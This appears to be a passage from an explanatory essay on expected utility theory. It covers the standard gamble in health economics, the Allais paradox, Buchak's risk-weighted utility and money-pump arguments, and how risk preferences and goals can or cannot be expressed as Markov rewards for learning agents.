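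A treatment's expected utility is therefore the chance of the best outcome in a simple gamble that is just as good as the treatment. We multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add the results because this gives the overall chance of the best outcome in a two-stage gamble. The proof does not require assuming that a rational person must care about averages.

Robinson and colleagues made the same kind of replacement in their survey to measure utilities for a single day with a seizure. They thought it would be too hard for people to weigh one bad day against immediate death. In their "chained" gamble, the bad result was a day in a severe health state, which they measured separately against death. The severe state had a mean utility of 0.318. A respondent who gives it this value and is indifferent at *p* = 0.4 in the chained gamble values the day with a seizure at 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.318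 = 0.59. This calculation is valid only if the respondent's preferences satisfy independence.

### Why zero and one are free choices

Nothing in the theorem requires death to be 0 or full health to be 1. As with the delivery robot's numbers, changing the zero and the unit alters no choice. The reason is visible in what a standard gamble measures. For an outcome *x* between a worse outcome *W* and a better one *B*, the indifference point is

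*p* = (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*W*)) / (*u*(*B*) − *u*(*W*))

Adding a constant to every utility changes neither difference, and multiplying by a positive number changes both by the same factor, so *p* stays the same. We can therefore use gambles to measure only the ratios of differences between utilities, not the absolute size of the utilities.

For the respondent with the state worse than death, setting the bad state at 0 and full health at 1 puts death at 0.8, the indifference point. To move death to 0 and keep full health at 1, we subtract 0.8 from each number and divide by 0.2, which puts the bad state at −4. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* changes units in much the same way. It sets death at 0 and the second-worst state at 1 to make the computation more stable, then rescales the results so that the best state is 1.

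QALYs require assumptions that don't follow from the four axioms. Treating ten years at 0.4 as equal to four years at 1 assumes that death is a true zero and that the goodness of a life is proportional to its length.

### Measuring beliefs as well as values

In a standard gamble, the interviewer states the probabilities, but a patient deciding about a real operation may have only a personal degree of belief that it will succeed. The decision theorist Fishburn notes in a review that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory bypasses such beliefs. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, had already shown in the 1920s how to measure degrees of belief by how far people are prepared to act on them.

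Ramsey began with an event that the person does not care about in itself, such as a coin landing heads. If the person is indifferent between winning a prize on heads and winning it on tails, they must believe each to degree one half. Ramsey then used gambles on this event to find the halfway point in utility between any two outcomes, and repeated the procedure to build a scale of utilities. The scale can be used to measure how strongly the person holds other beliefs. If a patient is indifferent between a health state with a utility of 0.9 and an operation that will either cure or kill them, they believe to degree 0.9 that the operation will succeed.

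In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a full system of axioms. If a person's choices between actions satisfy the axioms, those choices determine both probabilities and a utility function. The method requires a prize to be equally valuable whatever happens, which limits its use in medicine. A patient might prefer to bet £100 on surviving an operation even if they expect to die, because the money would be of little use to them after death. Moscati writes that, with Savage's extension, expected utility became the dominant economic model of individual choice under risk and uncertainty and remained so until at least the 1990s.

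### Goodness or willingness to gamble

Anna and Ben both say that life in a certain health state would be exactly halfway between death and full health. Anna is indifferent between the state and the gamble at *p* = 0.5. Ben dislikes taking chances, so he wants an 80% chance of a cure before he will risk his life. The standard gamble gives the state a utility of 0.5 for Anna and 0.8 for Ben. Either Ben is wrong about how good the state is for him, or his 0.8 measures something besides its goodness.

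In 1954, Daniel Ellsberg distinguished two meanings of "utility". Earlier economists had used the word for the satisfaction people get from things, which they compared without mentioning risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived their utility from people's choices between gambles and used it to predict further choices of that kind. The two quantities must rank riskless outcomes in the same order, but the differences between outcomes need not match. Fishburn, in *Expected Utility* (1988), likewise describes the 1944 theory as having Bernoulli's form but a radically different interpretation. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, reports that Savage warned against confusing the new utility with the "now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations".

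Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, show how the two quantities could be separated in principle. They imagine a second good that serves as a yardstick, so that one can say how many units of it any amount of money is worth, with no risk involved. Call this value *f*. If the amount of the yardstick someone has makes no difference to which monetary gambles they prefer, then utility must be either *f* itself or, up to a change of zero and unit,

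*u* = (1 − e^(−α*f*)) / α

where α measures a person's attitude to pure risk. For Anna and Ben, suppose that *f* is 0 for death, 0.5 for the health state and 1 for full health. Anna's utility is then simply *f*. An α of about 2.8 gives Ben his 0.8, because the formula makes the state's utility 1/(1 + e^(−α/2)) once it is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Both satisfy the axioms perfectly and both value the state equally, but one is more cautious. Gambles over health alone could not distinguish Ben from a third person who is neutral about pure risk and thinks the state is 80% of the way to full health.

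The economist John Harsanyi nevertheless read the number as well-being. From theorems he proved in the 1950s, he concluded that the overall good is a sum of people's utilities, which amounts to utilitarianism only if those utilities measure how well people's lives go. On this view, the risk people will run for something shows how much it matters to them. The philosopher John Broome defended this reading by explaining what it means for one loss to be twice as bad as another. He argued that such comparisons get their meaning from how we weigh goods and harms against each other, and that gambles are one place where we do so. If a one-third chance of one loss exactly balances a two-thirds chance of another, the first loss counts for twice as much.

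The economist Amartya Sen objected that nothing in the theorem supports Harsanyi's reading, and John Weymark later made the objection precise. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that it has become so common that Broome calls it "the standard objection". Suppose we square all the seizure patient's utilities, so that 0.504 becomes 0.254 and 0.337 becomes 0.114. The outcomes stay in the same order, and we can still predict the same choices between treatments if we take square roots before averaging. The squared numbers are less convenient, but that is no evidence that they are a worse measure of how good the patient's life is.

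Sen and Harsanyi argued about this in print but made little progress. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves quotes Harsanyi's complaint that Sen would use people's utilities to choose policies but refuse to call them welfare, a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen replied with an imaginary dialogue in which one speaker says that his welfare numbers come from introspection and cannot be related to observed behaviour. Broome and Mathias Risse argued that squaring the numbers matters, because only the original numbers and their rescalings give the right choices by simple averaging. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepted that he and Sen had overlooked this feature of the theory, but denied that it settles the normative question.

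Greaves thinks much of the dispute is about words. Before decision theory, she argues, "well-being" had no precise meaning that determined whether one improvement was twice as large as another. Harsanyi was therefore free to supply one, and could not have confused his utilities with some other exact quantity. This defence works less well for Anna and Ben if they can measure health states without using risk, since they would then have a second exact quantity to compare with utility.

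The dispute hardly matters for a patient's own choice between risky treatments, because we can correctly identify the treatments Ben would choose from his 0.8, whether it reflects how good his life is or how cautious he is. The dispute matters when someone uses the number for another purpose. If a health service treats Ben's 0.8 as a measure of how good his life is, it will conclude that a cure would do him less good than it would do Anna, when the only difference between them is that he dislikes risk.

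### Different methods, different values

Health economists have two other common ways to value a health state, neither of which involves risk. In the time trade-off, the respondent says how many years of full health would be as good as a longer period in the state. If 12 healthy years are as good as 20 years in the state, its value is 12/20 = 0.6. On a rating scale, the respondent marks where the state falls on a line between death and full health.

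Morimoto and Fukui found that rating scales strongly tended to give the lowest values and standard gambles the highest. The table shows three of the health states they reviewed.

| Health state | Rating scale | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness on one side after a stroke | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Severe angina (chest pain) | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Life after a kidney transplant | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

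The transplant figures show the opposite, but they pool groups of very different sizes, so some of the gap may come from differences in who answered. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, the same cancer patients used both methods, and their ratings were lower than their standard gamble values for every health state.

Some apparent disagreements arise only because the scales have different endpoints. Wang, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place on …*, asked 40 women to value possible results of surgery after a mastectomy. Having no reconstruction got a median rating of 0 out of 100, but a median standard gamble utility of 0.86. On the rating scale, 0 meant the least preferred of the nine results, while in the gamble it meant death, so both numbers could be right. Ratios of differences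 are a fairer test. On the rating scale, an excellent implant got 95 and a poor one 27.5, so the drop from excellent to poor was 71% as bad as the drop from excellent to no reconstruction. In the gamble, the three utilities were 0.99, 0.94 and 0.86, so the first drop was only about 38% as bad as the second. Ratios of medians are rough, but this gap is too large for the choice of zero and unit to explain.

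Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, tried to explain why standard gambles give higher values than time trade-offs. They asked students in Rotterdam to imagine reaching 50 in perfect health and then living with a disease for 20 years. For the mildest of three health states, the mean value among the 97 students in the analysis was 0.75 with the standard gamble and 0.665 with the time trade-off. For the worst state, the means were 0.518 and 0.39.

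One suspected cause is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Suppose a respondent treats the certain health state as the starting point, so that a cure is a gain and death a loss, and gives losses λ times their normal weight. If the state's true value is *U*, the respondent is indifferent when *p* × (1 − *U*) = λ × (1 − *p*) × *U*, which gives

*U* = *p* / (*p* + λ × (1 − *p*))

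The median λ among the students was 2. With that value and an indifference point of 0.75, *U* is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. Lipman and colleagues measured each student's loss aversion separately, along with how they weighted probabilities and how much they valued additional years of life. After the researchers corrected for all three, the two methods gave 0.506 and 0.492 for the mildest state, and 0.319 and 0.279 for the worst. The remaining differences were not statistically significant.

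This suggests that both methods may measure the same underlying value and distort it in different ways. But the result depends on the method of correction. When the researchers fitted standard mathematical curves to the students' answers, the gap for the mildest state remained, at 0.598 against 0.496. Twenty-nine of the students gave some health state a lower value than another that was no better in any respect. The corrected values are also far below 0.876, the mildest state's value on the official Dutch scale.

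Sen can point to the corrections as evidence that an indifference point is not yet a measure of goodness. Harsanyi could reply that people who give losses double weight do not satisfy the axioms, so their answers were never true von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. A health service still has to choose a number, and the methods give very different ones. Curing severe angina gains 0.65 QALYs per year of life by the rating scale, 0.44 by the time trade-off and 0.29 by the standard gamble. A treatment that just meets the service's limit on cost per QALY by the rating scale would cost more than twice the limit by the standard gamble.

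## Allais's choices: whether probability should count in proportion

The standard gamble works only for people whose preferences satisfy independence, and answers to the two choices Maurice Allais devised in 1952 suggest that many people's do not. Mongin (2018) thinks the finding may have had more impact than any of Allais's larger theories. Allais did not regard answers that violate independence as mistakes.

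One choice is between A and B, the other between C and D:

- A: 100 million francs for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- C: an 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A over B because even a 1% risk of missing a fortune seems too high. They also choose D over C, because they will probably win nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize.

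No utilities fit both answers. Since the zero and the unit are free, let nothing have a utility of 0 and 100 million a utility of 1, and let *k* be the utility of 500 million. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must have

1 > 0.10 × *k* + 0.89 × 1, so *k* < 1.1

and if the same person prefers D to C,

0.10 × *k* > 0.11 × 1, so *k* > 1.1

Diminishing marginal utility cannot help here. It can make *k* as small as we like, but not smaller and larger than 1.1 at once.

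Leonard Savage, whose axioms include a version of independence, gave the common answers himself when he first met the problem. He then rewrote the options as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, A and B give the same result, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. Savage decided that his preference for D had been an error and switched to C. Allais thought that the parts of a gamble cannot be valued separately in this way, because a 1% chance of nothing matters much more when the alternative is certain than when the alternative is itself unlikely to win anything.

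### How often people give these answers

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published versions of Allais's choices with smaller sums, in Israeli pounds. The sums were hypothetical. A typical family then earned about 3,000 pounds a month.

| Safer option | Riskier option | People asked | Chose the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 72 | 82% |
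| 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 | 72 | 17% |
| 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 95 | 80% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 95 | 35% |

The top two rows have the same structure as Allais's problem, and the bottom two show the common-ratio effect. Dividing both chances of winning by four should not change people's preference, but it turned a large majority for the safer option into a minority. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, although some effects were weaker than in the original.

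How people answer Allais's problem depends heavily on how researchers set it up. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a "fragile empirical finding". The paradox is most likely to appear with large imaginary prizes. In one of these experiments, by John Conlisk (1989), 44% of respondents gave Allais's pair of answers and 7% gave the reverse pair, B and C. When Conlisk presented the same gambles in three steps, so that the shared part was easy to see, 11% gave Allais's pair and 17% gave the reverse.

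Small real stakes can nearly remove the effect. Blavatskyy and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller in which only 6 of 74 students violated expected utility in either direction. The effect can also reverse. Allais moved 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize, ten to the highest prize and one to winning nothing. When experiments split the moved probability about evenly between the highest prize and nothing, more people tend to choose B and C. In one of these experiments, with real money, 56% chose B and C and only 3% chose Allais's pair.

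The reverse pair violates independence just as Allais's does, so the paradox's sensitivity to experimental design gives little support to the view that people maximise expected utility. The reverse pair is also a problem for theories designed specifically to explain Allais's pair. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) found a similar dependence on design in 143 versions of the common-ratio problem.

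### Weighted probabilities or a hard problem

Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation was prospect theory. Its main parts are a value function that is steeper for losses than for gains (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) and a function *w* that converts probabilities into weights. In the 1992 version, the weights apply to the chance of getting at least a given amount. The curve they fitted to people's choices between gains gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.186, an 11% chance 0.195 and a 99% chance 0.912. Going from 10% to 11% therefore adds 0.009, while going from 99% to certainty adds 0.088, about ten times as much.

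With these weights, A is better than B if *k* is below about 1.47, and D is better than C if *k* is above about 1.05. Anyone whose *k* lies between these values will give Allais's answers. The theory allows this pattern only for people to whom 500 million is not much better than 100 million.

A different explanation is that people find gambles hard to evaluate. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked subjects to value sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and ten were empty. The experimenter opened a box at random and paid out its contents under one rule, which makes the set a lottery. The set paid the average of all 100 boxes under the other rule, a certain $22.50. Oprea calls this a deterministic mirror of the lottery. Any valuation of the mirror other than $22.50 is wrong, whatever a person's attitude to risk.

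Subjects nevertheless undervalued mirrors of likely gains and overvalued mirrors of unlikely ones, much as they did with the lotteries. Across the eight sets designed to test for probability weighting, the pattern was about 97% as strong without risk as with it. People who made larger errors on mirrors also tended to depart further from expected value on lotteries. Oprea concludes that such patterns are largely mistakes caused by complexity and are weak evidence of people's taste for risk.

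Banki and colleagues (2025), in a comment on the paper, blame a confusing design. Three quarters of the subjects made errors on the comprehension questions, and these subjects produced most of the similarity between mirrors and lotteries. Banki and colleagues report that the rest valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts. Oprea replied that his findings still hold on average in that smaller group, and that some of the criticism addresses claims he did not make.

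Oprea's subjects priced single lotteries and did not face Allais's pairs. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) studied the common-ratio effect directly, in experiments with more than 4,000 people. Like Oprea, they used riskless tasks that looked like gambles, and they checked whether each subject had noticed the absence of risk. Among people who understood the tasks, the effect was robust with risk and much weaker without it, which is evidence against explaining it by poor arithmetic alone.

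It doesn't prove that the common-ratio effect is a considered preference. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, consider it an open question whether the effect is a mistake. They also looked at 948 choices between a sure payment and a gamble. People had faced each choice five times in a row, and they contradicted their own earlier answers more when the gamble's possible payments varied more. Risk itself may make these problems hard, in which case experiments that remove the risk also remove some of the difficulty.

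### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

Even if everyone who committed a violation understood the problem perfectly, they might still have chosen badly. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that some violations are rational. Buchak's rule takes into account the goodness and probability of each outcome, and also how much a chance of doing better should count against the risk of doing worse.

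List the outcomes from worst to best as *x₁*, *x₂*, … *xₙ*. The gamble guarantees at least *x₁*, and each later outcome offers a chance of some improvement. A risk function *r* sets how much weight each of these chances gets:

risk-weighted utility = *u*(*x₁*) + *r*(*P*(at least *x₂*)) × (*u*(*x₂*) − *u*(*x₁*)) + … + *r*(*P*(at least *xₙ*)) × (*u*(*xₙ*) − *u*(*xₙ₋₁*))

The function runs from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1 and never falls. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%, so the person is cautious.

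Take someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² for whom 500 million is twice as good as 100 million, so that *k* = 2. Option B guarantees nothing, offers a 99% chance of at least 100 million and a 10% chance of another 400 million on top:

B: 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901

Option A is worth 1, so it is better than B. Option C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so D is better. This risk function gives both of Allais's answers for any *k* between 1.21 and 2.99. An expected-utility maximiser with *k* = 2 would choose B and D.

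The formula has the same form as the one in the 1992 version of prospect theory, and the economist John Quiggin proposed a model of this kind in 1982. Buchak's version differs in purpose. A person who follows it still judges a 10% chance to be 10%, and *r* expresses their view of how to trade safety against opportunity.

Buchak's rule also gives a new reading of Ben, whose indifference point was 0.8 for a health state halfway between death and full health. Under this rule the state's utility is *r*(0.8), which is about 0.5 if Ben's risk function *r* is roughly *p* to the power 3.1. *r* then represents his caution, and his utilities can simply measure how good his life would be. However, a single standard gamble can no longer measure a utility, because the interviewer also has to find out *r*.

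Defenders of expected utility can also accommodate Allais's answers by describing the outcomes more finely. Winning nothing after turning down a certain fortune is bitterly disappointing, and so worse than winning nothing with D. For someone with *k* = 2, however, that outcome would need a utility below −9 to justify choosing A, so the disappointment would have to be more than nine times as bad as 100 million francs is good. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes a related objection to people who say they value the feeling of certainty. The feeling may be worth something, but a minute of it is a poor reason for a choice when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake. Also, if any two outcomes count as different whenever the alternatives were different, independence no longer rules out any pattern of choices.

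### The money pump

The usual argument that reason requires independence is that people who violate it can be led to pay money and get nothing in return. In Arbital's example, based on the common-ratio effect, a player prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million.

1. A switch is set to A. In one minute, someone will toss a coin. On heads, the player gets nothing. On tails, the player gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B.
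2. Before the toss, A therefore amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million. The player prefers B and pays a penny to move the switch.
3. The coin lands tails. Now A means a certain $1 million and B a 90% chance of $5 million. The player prefers A and pays another penny to move the switch back.
4. The switch is where it started, and the player is two pennies poorer.

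If the coin had landed heads, the player would have lost one penny and won nothing. The player would have done better to leave the switch alone however the coin landed, so the strategy is dominated.

A player who plans ahead can avoid this. Before paying the first penny, the player foresees wanting to move the switch back after tails. The penny would buy nothing, so the player keeps it and leaves the switch at A. But the player has passed up B, which looked better, only because they expect to switch back later. Such a player would pay for a lock that held the switch at B.

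Edward McClennen defended another solution, which he called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The player compares whole plans at the start, picks "move the switch to B and leave it there", and sticks to it after the toss. This costs one penny and buys a 45% chance of $5 million. No other plan does better in every outcome, so the resolute player has not followed a dominated strategy.

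The resolute player faces a difficulty after tails. A certain million is available for a penny, and the player would prefer it if the game began at that moment, but turns it down because of a plan made when heads was still possible. Johan Gustafsson objects in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that a rational choice should depend only on what the chooser can still bring about. The economist Mark Machina had already described a case that supports the resolute player. A mother has one treat and two children, and thinks it fairest to toss a coin. After the toss, the losing child points out that their mother prefers tossing a coin to simply giving the winner the treat, so she ought to toss again. She sensibly refuses because the loser has had a fair chance, which still matters to her even though the toss is over.

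Arbital acknowledges that its examples are not proofs, only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", but still claims that anyone whose choices fit no expected utility is following a dominated strategy. This is too strong. Suppose a player ranks whole plans by Buchak's rule, with an *r* that always rises with probability, and then carries out the best one. Making a plan worse in some cases and better in none always lowers its risk-weighted utility, so this player never picks a dominated plan, yet still gives Allais's answers. Deriving independence from exploitability requires assuming that each later choice ignores the past, which is close to what the argument was supposed to establish. Elliott Thornley goes further in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), arguing that the theorems people usually cite show only what follows if an agent satisfies certain axioms, not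 that agents must maximise expected utility or else follow dominated strategies.

### An agent that turns down a free reward

A learning agent's policy resembles a resolute plan, because training compares policies by the returns of whole runs, and the agent then acts on the policy it has learned. Engineers who want a cautious agent can therefore ask for a policy whose returns have a good average and a small spread. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance of the return from its own mean. The agent then maximises

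mean return − *b* × variance of the return

where *b* sets how heavily spread counts.

Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show what this does. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, here with equal probability. It then chooses whether a second reward is 0 or 1.

| Policy for the second reward | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Score with *b* = 1 | Score with *b* = 3 |
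|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Always take 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Repeat the first reward | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Take the opposite | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When *b* is above 2, the best policy is to take the opposite of whatever came first. But the agent is in the same state when it chooses, whichever reward it received, so a policy that depends only on the present state must treat the two cases the same way. With an ordinary Markov reward, some policy of that kind is always at least as good as any other, so no ordinary Markov reward can make taking the opposite the only best policy.

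The recommended behaviour is also strange, because after receiving 1, the agent turns down another 1 that it could have had without giving anything up. Always taking 1 gives a return of 1 or 2, while taking the opposite gives 1 every time, so the second policy is sometimes worse and never better. A variance penalty counts returns above the mean against a policy, just as it does returns below the mean. Neither Buchak's rule nor expected utility would recommend this behaviour to anyone who prefers more reward to less. If the agent applied the same formula again after the first reward, counting only rewards still to come, it would take the 1, because no uncertainty would be left. To follow its plan, it must, like the resolute player, give weight to a risk that is already over.

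### When a larger state is enough

Bowling and colleagues point out that enlarging the state solves the problem in this example. If the state at the second step includes the first reward, a policy can respond to it, and an ordinary reward can produce the behaviour that the penalty favours. With *b* = 3, the designer could give a run a reward of −3 if it totals 0, 1 if it totals 1 and −1 if it totals 2. An agent that maximises expected reward will then take the opposite of the first reward each time.

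These numbers come from the formula *G* − 3 × (*G* − 1)², where *G* is the total and 1 is the mean return of the best policy. In an environment where the best policy had a different mean return, the designer would need different numbers. No fixed reward for totals works in every environment, because a variance penalty violates independence. With *b* = 3, a certain return of 1 scores 1, and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75. If each option is changed so that the agent has a 50% chance of getting a return of 3 instead, the first becomes an even chance of 1 or 3 and scores −1, while the second scores about 0.19. Mixing both options with the same third one reverses their order, as in Allais's choices.

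Bernoulli's kind of caution doesn't cause this problem. If a designer thinks the goodness of a run is the square root of its total, the state only needs to include the total so far, and the reward for each step can be the increase in the square root. That reward is correct in every environment because the designer is still averaging a utility. The agent will avoid some risks, but it will never refuse a reward it can get without giving anything up.

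### Averaging the worst cases

Many engineers who worry about rare disasters replace variance with conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst runs, say the worst 20%. On the delivery robot's short route, the return is 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The worst 20% of runs are therefore half breakdowns and half quick arrivals, and their average return is −5.

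| Share of runs averaged | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 7 | 6 |
| Worst 75% | 6 | 6 |
| Worst 50% | 4 | 6 |
| Worst 20% | −5 | 6 |
| Worst 10% | −20 | 6 |

The robot takes the long route whenever the share is below 75%. The measure is a special case of Buchak's rule. When the share is the worst 20%, *r* gives no weight to improvements with a probability of 80% or less, then rises in a straight line to 1. The measure does not penalise good luck. In the example with two rewards, always taking 1 scores at least as well as taking the opposite, whatever share the designer picks. But the two policies tie if the share is 50% or less, because the measure ignores the better runs.

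Conditional value at risk generally needs memory too. An agent that has already had a bad run of rewards may have to act differently from one in the same place that has done well. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 how to handle this with an enlarged state. For a share α and a target return *t*, consider the average of

*t* − (shortfall of the return below *t*) / α

The highest value this average can reach, over all targets, is the conditional value at risk. On the short route, with α = 0.2 and *t* = 10, one run in ten breaks down and falls 30 short of the target. The average shortfall is therefore 3, which gives 10 − 3/0.2 = −5, as before. For any fixed target, the expression is an ordinary expected value, so an agent whose state includes its total so far can maximise it with a reward given at the end of the run. The designer then has to search for the best target, which depends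 on the environment, as the mean did for variance.

Choosing what share of the worst runs to average is as much a judgement about goodness and risk as choosing −20 for a breakdown. A very small share also slows learning. If the robot averages only the worst 1% of its runs, a simple learning method discards 99 of every 100 deliveries and may see very few breakdowns to learn from.

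## The reward hypothesis: when a goal can be written as a sum of rewards

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that an agent receives at each step. This is a stronger condition than maximising expected utility. If someone's preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy the four axioms behind the standard gamble, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives each whole history a utility, but it does not divide that utility into rewards for individual steps.

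A split always exists if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history up to then:

reward for step *t* after history *h* = *u*(*h*·*t*) − *u*(*h*)

Here *h*·*t* is the history *h* followed by the step *t*. Over a run, these increases add up to the utility of the whole history, but computing them requires a complete record of the run. If ten things can happen at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of twenty steps, and the same step may earn a different reward after each of them. Engineers therefore normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. It is hard to determine which goals a Markov reward can express.

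### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues prove a theorem about when a goal can be written as a sum of rewards. A step is an observation together with the action that follows it. One policy is better than another if, from some number of steps onwards, it always gives the better lottery over histories. They add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference to completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The new axiom concerns how adding the same step before both options affects a preference.

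The axiom needs a way to express how much better one option is than another, using preferences alone. Suppose *A* is better than *B* by the same amount as *C* is better than *D*. Then *u*(*A*) + *u*(*D*) = *u*(*B*) + *u*(*C*), so a fair coin toss between *A* and *D* is exactly as good as one between *B* and *C*. Biased coins can express other ratios in the same way. The axiom states that putting step *t* in front of both *A* and *B* multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ(*t*), which lies between 0 and 1. In symbols, with ~ for "exactly as good as",

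1/(1 + γ(*t*)) × (*t*·*A*) + γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*)) × *B* ~ 1/(1 + γ(*t*)) × (*t*·*B*) + γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*)) × *A*

This is easiest to understand when γ(*t*) is 1. Both gambles are then fair coin tosses, the first between "*t* and then *A*" and "*B* at once", and the second between "*t* and then *B*" and "*A* at once". The agent must not care whether *t* delays *A* or *B*, even if *A* is far better than *B*.

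The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward *r* and a discount γ such that the expected value of *u* ranks all lotteries correctly and

*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

The main step of the proof is short. Give the empty history a utility of 0, and let *r*(*t*) be the utility of the step *t* on its own. Now put *h* for *A* and the empty history for *B* in the axiom, replace each gamble by its expected utility and multiply by 1 + γ(*t*). The result is

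*u*(*t*·*h*) + γ(*t*) × 0 = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

Applying the formula again to *h*, and so on to the end of the run, gives a discounted sum of rewards. The same algebra in reverse shows that every Markov reward satisfies all five axioms, so a designer who writes such a reward has accepted them. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, the proof checker Li used.

The preferences also determine the discount, which may differ from step to step. If γ(*t*) is always 1, the utility is a plain sum of rewards. If γ(*t*) is 0 for some step, nothing after that step counts, as when a game ends.

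### One cup of coffee

Suppose the owner of an office robot wants exactly one cup of coffee. One cup is worth 1, and no coffee is worth 0, as are two cups or more. The theorem comes with a recipe for finding the discount that belongs to a step: compare the utility of doing it twice with the utility of doing it once. Since *u*(*t*·*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *r*(*t*), any step whose reward is not zero has

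γ(*t*) = *u*(*t*·*t*)/*u*(*t*) − 1

For serving a cup, this gives 0/1 − 1 = −1, which is outside the permitted range. Even if −1 were permitted, three cups would be worth 1 + (−1) × 0 = 1, so the robot could make up for the second cup by serving a third.

The minus sign reflects a change in the owner's preference after the first cup, from wanting a cup to preferring not to have one. An earlier theorem by Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh ruled out such reversals by assuming memorylessness, the axiom that putting the same step before two options never changes which is better. Temporal γ-indifference amounts to memorylessness plus the condition that no step magnifies the differences that come after it.

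Including the number of cups served in the state solves the problem. Serving the first cup can then earn a reward of 1, the second −1, and any later cup 0. The designer can track this count and compute the reward from it even if the robot's sensors don't show it, but the robot then has to remember how many cups it has served to know when to stop.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, finds the smallest sufficient memory for runs of limited length and for a wider class of preferences than expected sums. The method groups two histories together if they end in the same physical state, are equally good under every plan for the rest of the run, and remain so after any further step. In the coffee example, this gives three groups: no cup yet, one cup, and more than one. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*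 (2025) uses the theorem of Bowling and colleagues to construct rewards for agents whose state includes a running total, called a stock. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, mention that this makes it possible to have the goal of keeping a total within a certain range. Wanting one cup is a simple case.

With enough memory, any goal that satisfies the four classical axioms has a Markov reward. The fifth axiom mostly determines how much the agent or the designer has to remember. Memory cannot fully make up for a violation of one of the other four, such as the variance penalty's violation of independence.

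### Alice's task and Bob's reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started from behaviour instead of histories. They imagined a designer who must write a reward that gets a learning agent to carry out a task. The designer may describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. They proved that, for each kind of description, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

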